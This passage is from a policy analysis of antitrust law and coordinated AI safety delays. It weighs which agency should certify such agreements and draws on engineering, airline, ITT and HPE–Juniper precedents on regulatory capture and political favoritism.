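Congress would have to tell a certifier how to weigh the danger against the loss of competition, mainly because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' association's ethics code forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The trial judge condemned the rule without deciding whether price competition led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court took the case to settle whether he should have considered the evidence on that question.

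Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the judge was right not to look, because Congress had already decided in the Sherman Act that competition is good policy. An industry that disagrees must ask Congress for an exemption. Stevens noted that Congress had granted several, including for farm cooperatives, insurers and some newspapers.

He also refused to make an exception for dangerous products. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all hurt the public if companies make them badly, so exempting such products would amount to repealing the act. Belonging to a learned profession didn't exempt the engineers either, according to *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (2021), a legal analysis.

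The engineers also argued that their rule affected only the timing of competition, because a client could still bargain over the fee after choosing an engineer. The Court replied that bargaining with one seller is no substitute for competition among several. AI developers could make a somewhat better version of this argument, since customers could choose among all three models again on day 61. But the developers would still have restricted competition for 60 days, and safety would still not count in their favor.

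The decision may still allow a few kinds of safety agreements. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted in a footnote that companies may restrict how others market a product in order to protect the public, as long as the restriction doesn't harm competition. An agreement to run the same hacking test before every release might qualify by analogy, but a coordinated delay almost certainly wouldn't.

Stevens reasoned that the engineers' rule could protect the public only by keeping fees up, so any benefit depended on the same high fees that harmed customers. Coordinated delays are similar. The 60-day hold gives hospitals the full 60 days only if no other developer is close to selling an equally capable model, and then customers have nowhere else to go. If a fourth developer will sell one next week, customers lose little from the hold, but hospitals also gain little. A certifier that approved only delays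 with little effect on competition would therefore approve mostly delays that offer little protection.

Congress has set a test for this kind of weighing before. Three years after the Supreme Court blocked the Philadelphia bank merger, the Bank Merger Act of 1966 let regulators approve an anticompetitive merger if its benefit to the community clearly outweighed the harm. Courts apply the same test if the Justice Department sues. Congress could copy this test in an AI statute, but "clearly outweighed" would leave the certifier a good deal of discretion. Congress could narrow that discretion by setting the level of danger that justifies a delay and saying which side loses when the evidence is evenly balanced.

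### Whether antitrust agencies are fit to do it

One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce canvass said that weighing safety against lost competition is beyond the agencies' remit and expertise. The contributor also worried that if safety can excuse a loss of competition, other industries will ask the agencies for the same treatment in the name of whatever social goal is currently popular.

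A statute answers the objection that weighing danger against lost competition is outside the agencies' remit, and probably also the worry that other industries would claim the same exemption. If Congress lists the dangers that count, a steel company can't use the exemption for its climate policy. The agencies would find it harder to exclude other industries if they introduced the weighing themselves through guidance.

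The objection that the antitrust agencies lack technical expertise is stronger. They would need another organization's testers to decide whether three particular models are too dangerous to sell. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, evidently trusts the agencies to some extent, since it asked them to write safe harbors for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. But defining a type of acceptable agreement takes much less technical skill than judging the danger of particular models.

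No other candidate has all the necessary skill either. According to Felstead, Anthropic acknowledged in June that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or release. No one is an expert in how many lost subscriptions a safer hospital is worth, because that is a value judgment. This is the best argument for leaving as much of that judgment as possible to Congress.

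### Proving that a delay increases the danger

To stop a sincere delay under the Schiff–Banks bill, the Justice Department would have to weigh one danger against another and show a likely "overall increase" in the dangers listed in the Senate text. Anthropic has described how this could happen, warning that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

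To prove that the delay increased the danger, the department would need two forecasts, one with the delay and one without. Showing that the careless fourth developer's model was dangerous wouldn't be enough, because attackers could use that model whether or not the other three waited. But the delay might cause hospitals to lose a tool for finding their own security flaws, for example, or let the fourth developer earn enough from new customers to train a stronger model sooner. The department would need evidence about the safeguards on each model, how many customers would switch, and what defenders would do without the delayed models.

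The word "overall" makes this harder, because the agency would have to add up different kinds of danger. One listed danger is China developing AI in a way that threatens national security, so an administration that dislikes slowdowns could argue that almost any delay increases it. If the American lead is only four to six months, as the director of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress, a 60-day pause in development could erase a third to a half of it. A pause in releases might instead extend the lead, since Chinese labs need access to a model to distill it.

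The companies' notice would supply little of this evidence, because the bill doesn't require companies to attach test results. The bill also doesn't require the department to consult technical experts, and it gives the department no new power to collect evidence.

The department could use its existing civil investigative demands to compel companies, including the fourth developer, to hand over documents and answer questions, but it can't use them to make anyone run a new test. CAISI could run tests for the department if the developers cooperated, and intelligence agencies could estimate China's progress. Assembling this evidence for a judge would probably take longer than 60 days, so the provision would be more useful against delays lasting many months. Congress could easily improve the provision by requiring companies to include their test results and letting the department send them straight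 to CAISI.

### The 60-day hold under each candidate

In two hypothetical versions of the 60-day hold, the developers' tests show that beginners can use the new models to break into a copy of a hospital network.

In the useful version, no model on sale performs nearly as well, the fourth developer is six months behind, and hospitals can fix their worst flaws within 60 days. In the harmful version, models already on sale perform nearly as well, and one of the three developers couldn't have launched for seven weeks anyway because it lacked the computing power to serve customers.

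| Candidate | What it could establish itself | What it would have to borrow | More likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certifier | Nothing before the delay; a judge could learn most of the facts in a later lawsuit | Expert witnesses | Letting the harmful delay happen |
| Justice Department | Launch plans and the shortage of computing power | Tests of the new models and those on sale | Blocking the useful delay |
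| FTC | The same, and whether the developers' claims match their own records | The same tests | Blocking the useful delay |
| Commerce Department | How the new models compare with others CAISI has tested | Launch plans and economic analysis | Blocking the useful delay if the secretary decides; approving the harmful one if CAISI does |
| New AI regulator | Test results and progress at every large developer | Economic analysis | Approving the harmful delay |
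| National security body | Whether attackers are planning to use such models | Launch plans, economic analysis and probably CAISI's tests | Approving the harmful delay, unless the military wants the models |

The Antitrust Division would probably reject the harmful version, because its lawyers would find the shortage in the late developer's messages. But they would have trouble recognizing the useful version, because the test reports would look equally alarming in both and antitrust lawyers learn to distrust companies that give noble reasons for selling less. At a U.S. Department of Justice roundtable on exemptions, the opening speaker warned that unneeded ones have "a real cost to consumers". The FTC's staff would have the same training, and Law360 reports that its chair already doubts the companies are sincere.

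CAISI would be better at telling the two versions apart, provided it had tested the models on sale. It might miss the shortage, but that matters less than it seems because a developer can benefit from a delay that is also necessary. The harmful version is useless because attackers can already get nearly the same help elsewhere, so the test results are more informative than the emails for this pair of cases. The emails and market data would matter more for an agreement on common standards, which might be harmless to security but ruinous for small companies.

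Technical staff would tend to approve too many delays, the opposite mistake from antitrust lawyers. If they rejected a delay and someone then used the model to attack a hospital, people would ask why they had ignored the test results. An unnecessary delay would hurt millions of customers slightly, and few of them would know whom to blame. An AI regulator's staff and security officials would have the same incentive, and security officials also see attackers' plans every day. The Commerce Secretary would worry more about exports, so it matters whether he or CAISI signs the certificate.

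Without a certifier, companies could easily start a harmful delay as soon as they filed a notice, or never start a useful one because a cautious lawyer advised against it.

The two mistakes aren't equally harmful. If the certifier refuses, each developer can still delay on its own and the government can still ask it to, but if one releases its model, nobody can take back what attackers have learned from it. An unnecessary 60-day delay deprives customers of a better product for two months, and the companies may learn about one another's plans. A certifier should therefore probably lean toward approving short delays over severe dangers. It should be much harder to persuade at the third or fourth renewal, when customers have lost more and the developers have had time to find a milder solution.

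### One decision or two

Because testers and antitrust lawyers tend to make opposite mistakes, Congress could divide the work. A technical body such as CAISI would determine whether the danger was real, and an antitrust agency would judge whether the agreement restricted competition more than necessary. The Attorney General already shares decisions with another official on export certificates and section 708 agreements, but neither arrangement requires an independent technical finding.

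In the airline industry, by contrast, the Transportation Department can exempt international alliances from antitrust law on its own, while the Justice Department can only comment. The Transportation Department must reject an alliance that would substantially reduce competition, unless the alliance is necessary for an important public benefit that no materially less anticompetitive alternative can achieve. In 2009 the Justice Department objected to much of the immunity that Continental, United and their partners in the Star Alliance wanted, but the Transportation Department granted most of it. Kallay (2025), in *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Dina Kallay Delivers Virtual Remarks*, used two airline cases to discuss the enormous effect government intervention can have on competition.

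A single agency can decide quickly, can't blame another agency, and can consider all the facts together. But whoever runs it may distort the answer to one question to get the result they want on another. An AI regulator that wants a delay could overstate the danger, just as an airline regulator that wants an alliance can overstate its public benefits.

Splitting the decision makes that harder, because the testers have to publish or at least record their finding before anyone weighs it. The main weakness of a split is that two of the four questions don't clearly belong to either agency. Whether the delay would reduce the danger depends partly on tests and partly on what the fourth developer plans to sell. Testers can list the milder measures that would work, but antitrust lawyers are better at judging which would harm competition least. If each agency assumes the other has checked the fourth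 developer, they could approve a useless delay.

If both agencies had to approve, either could also refuse, which could block even more useful delays than the Antitrust Division would alone. Congress could avoid this by giving both agencies the same file and the same ten days to review it, and making CAISI responsible for judging whether the delay would reduce the danger. The antitrust agency could insist on a milder measure from CAISI's list, but it couldn't refuse merely because customers would lose something. The statute would set how much danger justified that loss.

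A private body could also do the testing, such as the independent auditor in one of the pause designs that Felstead discusses. The auditor could send its results to the antitrust agency as well as the developers. This might work while CAISI is short of staff, but the government would have to choose the auditor, since developers who want a delay would prefer one who is quick to judge a model dangerous.

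### What a trial would have to show

No agency appears to have tested either arrangement on AI safety agreements. A trial wouldn't need real certificates, so it could start before Congress passed anything. The government could give the same practice applications to one team acting as a single certifier and to two teams acting as a split one. Some applications could draw on real disputes, such as those over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Others would be invented, including cartels that submit impressive safety reports and urgently needed delays proposed by companies whose emails suggest they want to limit competition.

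The single certifier would have to show that its view of the danger didn't depend on its view of the market. The organizers could check this by giving it two applications with identical test results but different market shares. If it found the danger smaller when the companies were larger, its view of the market would be influencing its view of the danger. The split certifier would have to show that nobody overlooked the fourth developer and that both halves finished within ten days.

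Both would also have to make forecasts, for example of the chance that a model outside the agreement would match the delayed ones within 60 days, or that hospitals would fix a particular flaw by then. The organizers could check these forecasts later, even if no developer delayed anything. They could rarely check what an attacker would have done with a model that nobody released, so the trial would measure speed and consistency better than lives saved.

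The result would be most useful if the government decided in advance which findings would change its mind. If a single certifier caught as many fake dangers and disguised cartels as two agencies sharing the decision, and did it faster, adding the second agency wouldn't be worthwhile. If the single certifier approved the cartels with the most frightening test reports, or rejected every company with an embarrassing email, Congress would have good reason to divide the decision.

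## Whether a specialized agency comes to serve its industry

Splitting the decision between CAISI and an antitrust agency would achieve little if CAISI's staff gradually adopted the developers' views. Critics of specialized agencies expect that to happen to any office that deals with one industry every day. Airlines are the best historical test, because two agencies in turn have had the power to exempt them from antitrust law while the Justice Department objected.

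### What the theory predicts

The economist George Stigler gave the standard account in his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation", where he wrote that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This idea is now called capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

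Stigler reasoned that a few companies can organize more easily than millions of customers, as ProMarket (2021) explains. Companies that each stand to gain millions will pay for lobbyists and campaigns, and will find jobs for politicians who leave office. Customers who each lose a few dollars won't do any of this, and most never learn what they lost. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines and had not let any new major carrier start since its creation in 1938.

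Critics accept that agencies sometimes come to serve their industries but doubt that this happens "as a rule". A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, argued in 1976 that politicians also need customers' votes, so an industry rarely gets everything it wants. Others object that scholars often infer capture from any decision that pleases an industry, when the industry may have been right. The theory also has difficulty explaining why Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, although most of the large carriers opposed it, and then abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board.

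A certifier of AI safety agreements would have perhaps five regular applicants, and they would supply most of its evidence. Under Stigler's theory, it would approve most applications, attach mild conditions and adopt the applicants' description of the danger. The first approval would be weak evidence that the agency serves the industry, since an honest certifier might also approve a delay in an emergency. Renewals are a better test, because the original reason for the delay may no longer apply by then.

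### Airlines that agreed to fly less

In 1971 the Civil Aeronautics Board let American, TWA and United jointly cut flights on long routes, including New York–Los Angeles and New York–San Francisco. Large new jets and a weak economy had left the three airlines with too many empty seats. Because the Board also controlled fares, the airlines could profit from fuller planes but couldn't freely raise prices. In May 1973 they signed an agreement covering four routes, again for economic reasons.

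The D.C. Circuit's *U.S. v. C. A. B* (1975) describes how the Board responded to the oil crisis. On October 12, 1973, the government announced that it would ration jet fuel, and on the same day the Board, without waiting for a request, invited airlines to discuss their schedules with one another. American, TWA and United agreed to reduce flights on 20 routes for six months. They applied for approval on October 23, and the Board approved the plan eight days later.

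The Board plausibly feared that if the airlines cut flights separately, they would abandon lightly traveled routes and bunch the remaining flights at the busiest times. The Justice Department replied that the airlines hadn't shown they needed an agreement to avoid this. The Transportation Department also objected, as did Braniff, a smaller rival, which feared that the three airlines would use the fuel they saved to fly more on routes where they competed with it. Similarly, an AI developer outside an agreement to delay training a model might worry that its rivals would use the freed chips for another product.

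The agreements expired in April 1974, after the Arab oil embargo ended. The airlines asked for almost identical ones, and in July the Board approved them three to two. It also approved the four-route agreement from 1973 as a way to save fuel, although that agreement had nothing to do with fuel. In November it gave interim approval to another extension, which would have continued the emergency measure into June 1975.

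The Antitrust Division challenged the Board in court. In April 1975 the judges accepted the rushed approval of October 1973 but set aside the one from July 1974. The Board had offered "little more than speculation" that competition would waste fuel, and it had neither held a hearing nor let airlines compete on a few routes to test this. The case is therefore much better evidence of how the Board made decisions than of what passengers lost. The Board appears to have abandoned capacity agreements later that year.

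This is the closest precedent for a coordinated delay, because competitors jointly sold less of their product and gave a public reason for it. It fits Stigler's theory fairly well, especially the renewals and the later use of an emergency to justify an ordinary commercial agreement. But two of the Board's five members voted no, and officials who had spent their careers planning airline schedules may sincerely have preferred planning to competition. Either way, the lesson for an AI certifier is that eight days was enough for a defensible first decision, and that the Board went wrong when it renewed the agreements without new evidence.

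### Immunity for airline alliances

The Transportation Department still grants antitrust immunity to international airline alliances. Alliance partners usually sell seats on one another's flights, and immunity also lets them set fares and schedules together. Airlines want this partly because foreign ownership rules prevent them from merging across borders. The Justice Department took over the review of airline mergers from the Transportation Department in the late 1980s, but not the review of alliances.

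The Transportation Department has often been more generous with antitrust immunity than the Justice Department. In 1996 Justice asked it to exclude seven routes from the immunity of an alliance between Delta and three European airlines, and it excluded three, according to Economists Incorporated's *DOT and DOJ Provide Differing Views on Application by Continental Airlines*. But *Alliances & Systems Competition* (Moss and Reitzes, 2008) reports that in late 2005 the department, at Justice's urging, refused a large request for transatlantic immunity from six members of the SkyTeam alliance. That refusal is hard to reconcile with the simple view that the airlines had captured the department, though it granted the same six airlines immunity in 2008.

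*Final Descent?* (Bradshaw and Patel, 2009) calls the dispute over Continental Airlines joining the Star Alliance in 2009 arguably the agencies' widest rift since modern immunity grants began. The Department of Justice (2009) estimated that nonstop fares across the Atlantic rise by 15% when a route goes from two competitors to one, and by 6.6% when it goes from three to two. It wanted to exclude ten routes, along with those to China, from the immunity. It was also unconvinced by the airlines' statement that they wouldn't go ahead without immunity, much as Treasury Secretary Bessent doubts that AI developers need permission to slow down.

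The Transportation Department rejected Justice's view that nonstop flights are a separate market. It still excluded from the exemption some routes where two nonstop competitors would have become one, though it let the partners coordinate most corporate and group fares even there. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood said the decision would help consumers and "preserve jobs in the airline industry", according to AviationPros' *DOT Approves Star Alliance Plan to Add Continental, Establish Joint Venture*. An antitrust agency wouldn't normally count preserving jobs as a benefit. That October two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, told LaHood that their antitrust subcommittee would examine whether his department should have the final say, Hogan Lovells reports.

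Foreign policy, as well as capture, could explain the department's generosity. For years the department used immunity to persuade other countries to sign "open skies" agreements, which let airlines fly between the United States and the other country without limits on routes or flights. The statute lets it count foreign policy as a public benefit. An agency can favor an industry because that industry helps the agency carry out its own plans, and Commerce, which promotes American AI abroad, might do so too.

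### What happened to fares

If the Transportation Department had merely served the airlines, immunity should have left passengers worse off overall. Economists disagree about whether it did, mainly because immunity affects two groups of passengers differently. Someone flying from a small American city to a small European one usually needs two airlines. If each airline sets its part of the fare separately, each adds its own markup and the total is too high. Partners who set the fare together have a reason to lower it. But passengers flying between two large hubs may have been choosing between those same two airlines, which no longer compete once they set fares together.

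Gillespie and Richard (2011), in *Antitrust Immunity and International Airline Alliances*, compared 115 nonstop transatlantic routes between 2005 and 2010, treating immunized partners as one competitor. One-way fares averaged $31 more on routes with one competitor than on routes with two. They also compared 1.9 million connecting tickets and concluded that alliances could lower those fares without immunity. Both economists worked for the Antitrust Division of the U.S. Department of Justice. The Department made the same argument when it opposed immunity for American Airlines and British Airways, saying that immunized partners charged 3.6% more on connecting trips than alliance partners without immunity.

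Brueckner and Singer's *Pricing by international airline alliances* (2019) used more than 4 million average fares for connecting trips from 1997 to 2016, including confidential data from foreign airlines. The Transportation Department paid for the work. A third study, *Airline Cooperation and International Travel*, looked separately at joint ventures, in which partners share revenue no matter whose plane a passenger takes.

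| Study | Connecting fares, compared with unrelated airlines | Nonstop fares where partners overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and Richard | About 3% lower, with immunity responsible for at most 1.8 points | About 7% higher for each competitor lost |
| *Airline Cooperation and International Travel* | About 8% lower for joint ventures; immunity alone adds little to an ordinary alliance | No general increase |
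| Brueckner and Singer | 6.4% lower with immunity, 7.2% lower for joint ventures | About 7% higher in later years |

The nonstop figure for Brueckner and Singer comes from UCI News. They also simulated the end of the alliances and found that connecting passengers would lose more than nonstop passengers would gain. That result favors the department that paid for the study, but they also confirmed Justice's main complaint about nonstop routes, which most earlier studies had not. Although the study supported its policy, the department received it in September 2017 and didn't allow its release until spring 2019.

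On this evidence, the Transportation Department was probably right that alliances help passengers overall, and Justice was probably right that they harm some of them. The two sides still dispute whether the alliances needed immunity to produce the benefits, and that question would also matter for AI safety agreements. For example, three developers might show that a 60-day delay protects hospitals without showing that they needed an agreement to carry it out.

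Temporary immunity can also raise prices. Gillespie and Richard cite a study of two Hawaiian airlines that received it in 2002 and 2003, which found that fares between the islands rose by more than 30% during that period. The two airlines competed directly on those routes, as AI developers do when they sell similar models.

### The attempt to end Delta and Aeromexico's immunity

The Transportation Department's most recent major decision went against the airlines. In 2016 it approved a joint venture between Delta and Aeromexico after examining 1,687 pairs of cities. It concluded that only small markets, with less than 1% of passengers between the United States and Mexico, would lose a competitor. But the partners would control almost half of the takeoff and landing slots at Mexico City's main airport, so the department made them give up 24 pairs of slots there and limited the antitrust immunity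 to five years.

When Delta and Aeroméxico applied to renew their antitrust immunity in 2022, the Department of Transportation extended it while considering the request. Meanwhile, Mexico took slots from U.S. airlines at Mexico City's main airport and banned cargo-only flights there. The department proposed ending the immunity in 2024, and the Justice Department supported the plan in August 2025, according to AirlineGeeks' *DOJ Backs DOT Move Against Delta-Aeroméxico Immunity* (2025). The Department of Transportation issued its final order that September, and it would have taken effect on January 1, 2026.

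In November 2025, a federal appeals court suspended the Department of Transportation's order ending its approval of the Delta–Aeroméxico joint venture, and on August 20, 2026, it threw the order out. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Delta Air Lines Inc. v. U.S. Department of Transportation* (2026), the majority objected that the department had abandoned its usual market-by-market analysis and relied, without explaining why, on a single airport that handles only 21% of flights between the United States and Mexico. All three judges also faulted the department for insisting on full open skies in Mexico after approving two similar ventures at a restricted Tokyo airport. DLA Piper's *Eleventh Circuit vacates DOT order terminating the Delta–Aeroméxico joint venture’s approval* (2026) explains that the court didn't decide whether the venture deserves immunity and that the department can try again. The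 department limited the immunity to five years, but it has lasted almost ten so far.

The 2025 order is evidence against the idea that the department always sides with airlines, though the department's dispute was largely with the Mexican government. It also shows that an exemption can be hard to withdraw even when the specialized agency and the Justice Department agree. The majority required the department to do the same full analysis to end approval as to grant it. One judge disagreed on that point and would have let the department focus on the problems it had identified at the start. Congress could avoid this problem for an AI certifier by letting certificates expire and forbidding automatic extensions, so that developers would have to justify more time.

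### An antitrust agency can be too distant

A general antitrust agency deals with too many industries to depend on any one of them, but it may overlook benefits outside the market it is examining. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Airline Joint Ventures and the Single Market Rule*, explains that American merger law condemns a deal that harms competition in one market even if it helps people in another. Courts are less settled on whether this rule applies to joint ventures. If applied strictly to airlines, the rule could block an alliance that raised fares between New York and Copenhagen, however much connecting passengers saved.

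The problem is worse for AI safety agreements because hospital patients may gain from a delay while subscribers lose. An agency that compared only the subscribers' gains and losses would have no reason to approve such an agreement.

The Justice Department was less rigid than this in 2009. It accepted that public benefits could outweigh harm to competition, as long as the airlines proved they needed immunity and asked for no more than they needed. It recommended a smaller exemption rather than none. With a suitable statute, its lawyers could probably apply a similar test to AI, but they would depend on a technical agency close to the developers to judge how large the benefit was.

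### What is different about AI

The leading AI developers can organize easily because there are few of them, as their joint safety work in 2026 showed. Ordinary subscribers resemble Stigler's customers, since each loses little by waiting two months for a better model. Businesses that build products on these models lose more and can afford lobbyists.

The developers also don't all want the same thing. A company left out of a delay has a reason to tell the certifier what is wrong with it, as Braniff did in 1973. So does a company that joined but suspects its partners of cheating. This rivalry protects against capture, but only if outsiders learn about an application in time to comment. It would fail if every large developer joined the agreement, because only small companies with less evidence would be left to object.

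Staff already move between the developers and the government. Paul Christiano, who led AI safety work at CAISI's predecessor, had earlier worked at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the predecessor's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Michael Kratsios moved that year from Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers, to the White House science office. These moves do not show that anyone did a favor for an employer. The government needs people who understand advanced models, and there are few places to learn about them outside the companies that build them.

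The more likely problem is a shared outlook. A tester who spent years at a safety-minded developer may find its warnings convincing before looking at the data, and one who hopes to work there next may not want to call them exaggerated. Federal law already limits how senior officials can lobby their old agency for a year after they leave, but they can take a job at a company it oversees. Congress could bar the certifier's staff from working for an applicant for a year or two. That would leave fewer good candidates, especially since the companies pay far more.

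CAISI relies on developers to give it access to models voluntarily, which adds to the risk that it would come to serve them. Its testers do routinely run models themselves, whereas the Civil Aeronautics Board never tested its forecasts of what airlines would do if they competed. But no test of a model can show whether the developers would have waited without the agreement, so the certifier would depend heavily on its applicants to answer that question.

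Little that happened in 2026 suggests that developers have captured the federal government as a whole. The administration dismissed their request for an exemption, and Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. But political leaders made those decisions in highly public disputes. Capture is more likely in routine decisions, such as the fourth renewal of a technical agreement that few people outside the industry have heard of.

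Justice achieved more by suing the Board in 1974 than it usually has by commenting on airline alliances, which suggests that someone should have the right to challenge such a renewal in court. A suit by Justice would be harder to repeat if Commerce issued the certificates, because the president could tell the Antitrust Division to drop the case. Congress should therefore also let competing developers and large customers sue, since they wouldn't need the president's permission.

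## Whether exemptions would be traded for political favor

A president who can tell the Antitrust Division to drop a lawsuit can also tell a certifier which developers to approve. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can fire any official who might plausibly sign a certificate. A president can arrange a political favor in one phone call, while regulatory capture develops over years as an agency and the industry it regulates come to share staff and habits.

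### Why a certificate is easy to trade

A certificate for a 60-day hold would be valuable because it could protect three developers from treble-damages claims on behalf of every subscriber. The certifier would decide each application separately, using evidence that outsiders mostly couldn't see and that honest experts would interpret differently. An official who wanted to help a friend or hurt a critic could therefore nearly always give a respectable reason. The official could also block an agreement without refusing it, since asking for more documents would cause enough delay if the danger is a matter of weeks.

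The few companies that would seek exemptions also want contracts, export licenses and permits for data centers, so they have plenty to bargain over. A developer with an application pending may announce a factory or stop criticizing the president without anyone proposing a trade. It can also change how its chatbot answers political questions, a favor most companies can't offer.

A president could still lawfully set policy for the certifier, such as telling it to distrust all coordinated delays or to give priority to cyberattacks. Presidents have even intervened in individual cases for public reasons. In 1953 Harry Truman ended a criminal investigation of the big oil companies, citing national security, and left the government to bring a civil case. In 1984 Ronald Reagan closed a criminal investigation of transatlantic airlines during a dispute with Britain.

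A decision is based on favor rather than policy if an otherwise identical applicant with different political allies would have received a different result. Punishing a company for its opinions is illegal regardless of who can fire the certifier. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not use their regulatory power to coerce others into suppressing speech, and a judge also relied on the First Amendment in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But a company has to prove the official's motive, which is difficult if the official recorded a different reason for the decision.

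### Nixon and ITT

In 1969 the Justice Department sued the conglomerate ITT over several acquisitions. On April 19, 1971, in a phone call taped by his own recording system, President Richard Nixon ordered Deputy Attorney General Richard Kleindienst to drop an appeal in one of the cases and threatened to fire the head of the Antitrust Division. Nixon backed down two days later, after his attorney general warned him about the political damage.

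The department settled that summer and let ITT keep the Hartford Fire Insurance Company if it sold some smaller subsidiaries. Around the same time, an ITT subsidiary pledged money to bring the 1972 Republican convention to San Diego. The tape proves that Nixon interfered in a case, but not that the pledge bought the settlement, and prosecutors never charged anyone with making that trade. Kleindienst later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for failing to testify fully to the Senate about the affair.

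Congress responded in 1974 with the Tunney Act. Its sponsor, Senator John Tunney, wanted to bring antitrust settlements "into the full light of day", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026). Before a judge reviews a settlement, the Justice Department must take public comments for 60 days and describe the alternatives it considered. The companies must disclose their contacts with federal officials about the settlement, except for their trial lawyers' contacts with the department.

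### The Hewlett Packard Enterprise settlement

The same court order deals with the most serious recent test of the act. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organizations. Together with Cisco, the largest, they had over 70% of the market.

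HPE hired three well-connected lobbyists that month. William Levi had recommended candidates for the department's top jobs, probably including several officials who later handled the case. Mike Davis was an old friend of Gail Slater, who would soon lead the Antitrust Division. When the department sued, Davis had written on X, "You must sue." Arthur Schwartz reportedly had ties to the vice president and the CIA director.

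HPE offered to license some of Juniper's software and drafted an "Invest in America" plan that promised more than $70 billion of domestic investment over five years. Slater's deputies wanted HPE to sell Juniper's wireless business instead. One of them, William Rinner, said in a June 4 speech that the Division did "not plan to hash out merger settlements over martinis."

HPE then went to their superiors. By June 27 it had a deal with Stanley Woodward, the acting associate attorney general, who had taken over the talks from the department's chief of staff, Chad Mizelle. HPE would license the software and sell Instant On, a business with about 0.1% of the market by one estimate. The investment plan was not in the final terms. HPE drafted the government's public explanation of the settlement, and Rinner testified that the department changed little except to remove a promise about prices.

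In July the department fired Rinner and Roger Alford, Slater's principal deputy. Twelve states and the District of Columbia then joined the court case and spent almost three months collecting documents and testimony, which provide much of the evidence.

| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Department leaders accepted terms that the Division's officials had rejected | Emails and testimony | Established |
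| HPE failed to disclose lobbying contacts, including meetings with CIA and Defense Department officials | Court finding | Established |
| Davis told Slater he would "destroy" her job unless she approved the settlement | Alford's account of what Slater told him | Alleged, second-hand |
| The department fired Alford and Rinner for opposing the settlement | What someone told Alford afterwards; the department says insubordination | Disputed |
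| HPE got the settlement in return for promises to invest | Draft plans; HPE denies any side deal | Not shown |

On August 12, 2026, Judge P. Casey Pitts approved the settlement. He found that HPE and the government had both broken the act's disclosure rules, but that the states had since supplied what was missing. The combined company would have about 27% of the market, below the 30% at which the Supreme Court has presumed a merger illegal, so the government might have lost at trial. If he had rejected the settlement, the department could have dropped the case and let the merger stand without conditions. He also held that the act doesn't let a judge reject a settlement solely because of how the parties reached it.

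Both sides slightly overstated the ruling. Gibson Dunn, which represented HPE, wrote that the court had rejected each of the states' substantive challenges, but Pitts agreed with the states that the settlement wouldn't fully repair the loss of competition. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval*, from the California Attorney General's Office, said the administration had threatened to dismiss the suit, but the order mentions only the possibility of dismissal.

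The case is weaker evidence of a bad settlement than is commonly thought because, according to the order, the Antitrust Division's staff may have recommended against suing. It is much stronger evidence that a company with the right lobbyists can get a second hearing from more senior officials. A developer whose application failed at the Division might seek the same kind of second hearing.

### Who ran the Division afterwards

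Slater left on February 12, 2026, weeks before the trial of the department's case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster. She announced it as her own decision, but people familiar with the matter said the White House had asked for her resignation, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Antitrust Boss Quit as White House Sought Ouster*. Alford (2026), an informed but hardly neutral witness, told a House hearing in *Corruption Takes Center Stage* that the department later settled that case too, while state attorneys general carried on and won a jury verdict.

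According to Rajan (2026), a Reuters report that cites MLex, Omeed Assefi ran the Division until June, when the department's new head, Todd Blanche, signed a memo giving the job's powers to Woodward. Woodward had earlier settled with HPE over the Division's objections. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that there was no formal announcement and no consultation with the Senate.

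Trump's nominee for the permanent post, Adam Candeub, had his Senate hearing on August 5. *Trump's antitrust pointman could reshape Big Tech cases against Google and Apple* (Mallon, 2026) describes him as a leading critic of big technology companies. There is no sign of a confirmation vote. If the Schiff–Banks bill had become law over the summer, Woodward would probably have read the notices.

The department punishes companies that abuse a certificate mainly by prosecuting them, so its handling of corporate crime matters here. Observers told CBS News that Woodward has repeatedly intervened in pending criminal cases involving corporations (*You can't put a company in jail*). The president can also pardon individuals, and Alford cites the president's pardon of Tim Leiweke, an arena executive accused of bid rigging, as another example of politicized antitrust enforcement. Well-connected executives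 may fear prison less than Congress intended when it passed the Sherman Act.

Warren and Klobuchar are among the lawmakers who asked the department's inspector general to look into possible misconduct by Woodward, Blanche and others. Their request does not establish that any misconduct occurred.

### Omnicom and political advertising

The FTC has attached a political condition to a merger approval. In June 2025 it let Omnicom, an advertising group, buy its rival Interpublic for about $13.5 billion. Under the consent order, which became final that September, Omnicom may not agree with others to keep advertising away from publishers because of their political views. Individual advertisers can still choose where their own ads run.

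The terms are public, so the dispute is about the motive. Ferguson, the FTC's chair, argued that advertising agencies had a history of coordinating boycotts and that the merger would make this coordination easier. A boycott organized by competitors is a normal antitrust concern. Critics replied that the condition had little to do with the merger's effect on prices, and that it helped conservative publishers and Elon Musk's X, which had complained of such boycotts. No public evidence shows that anyone asked for the condition as a favor.

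A certifier could attach a similar condition to an AI safety agreement, for instance that the developers must not coordinate on limiting political answers. The certifier would then be judging whether a chatbot was politically biased, and could reopen the question whenever the certificate came up for renewal, even though the condition itself sounds neutral and might be sensible.

### What the officials say in their defense

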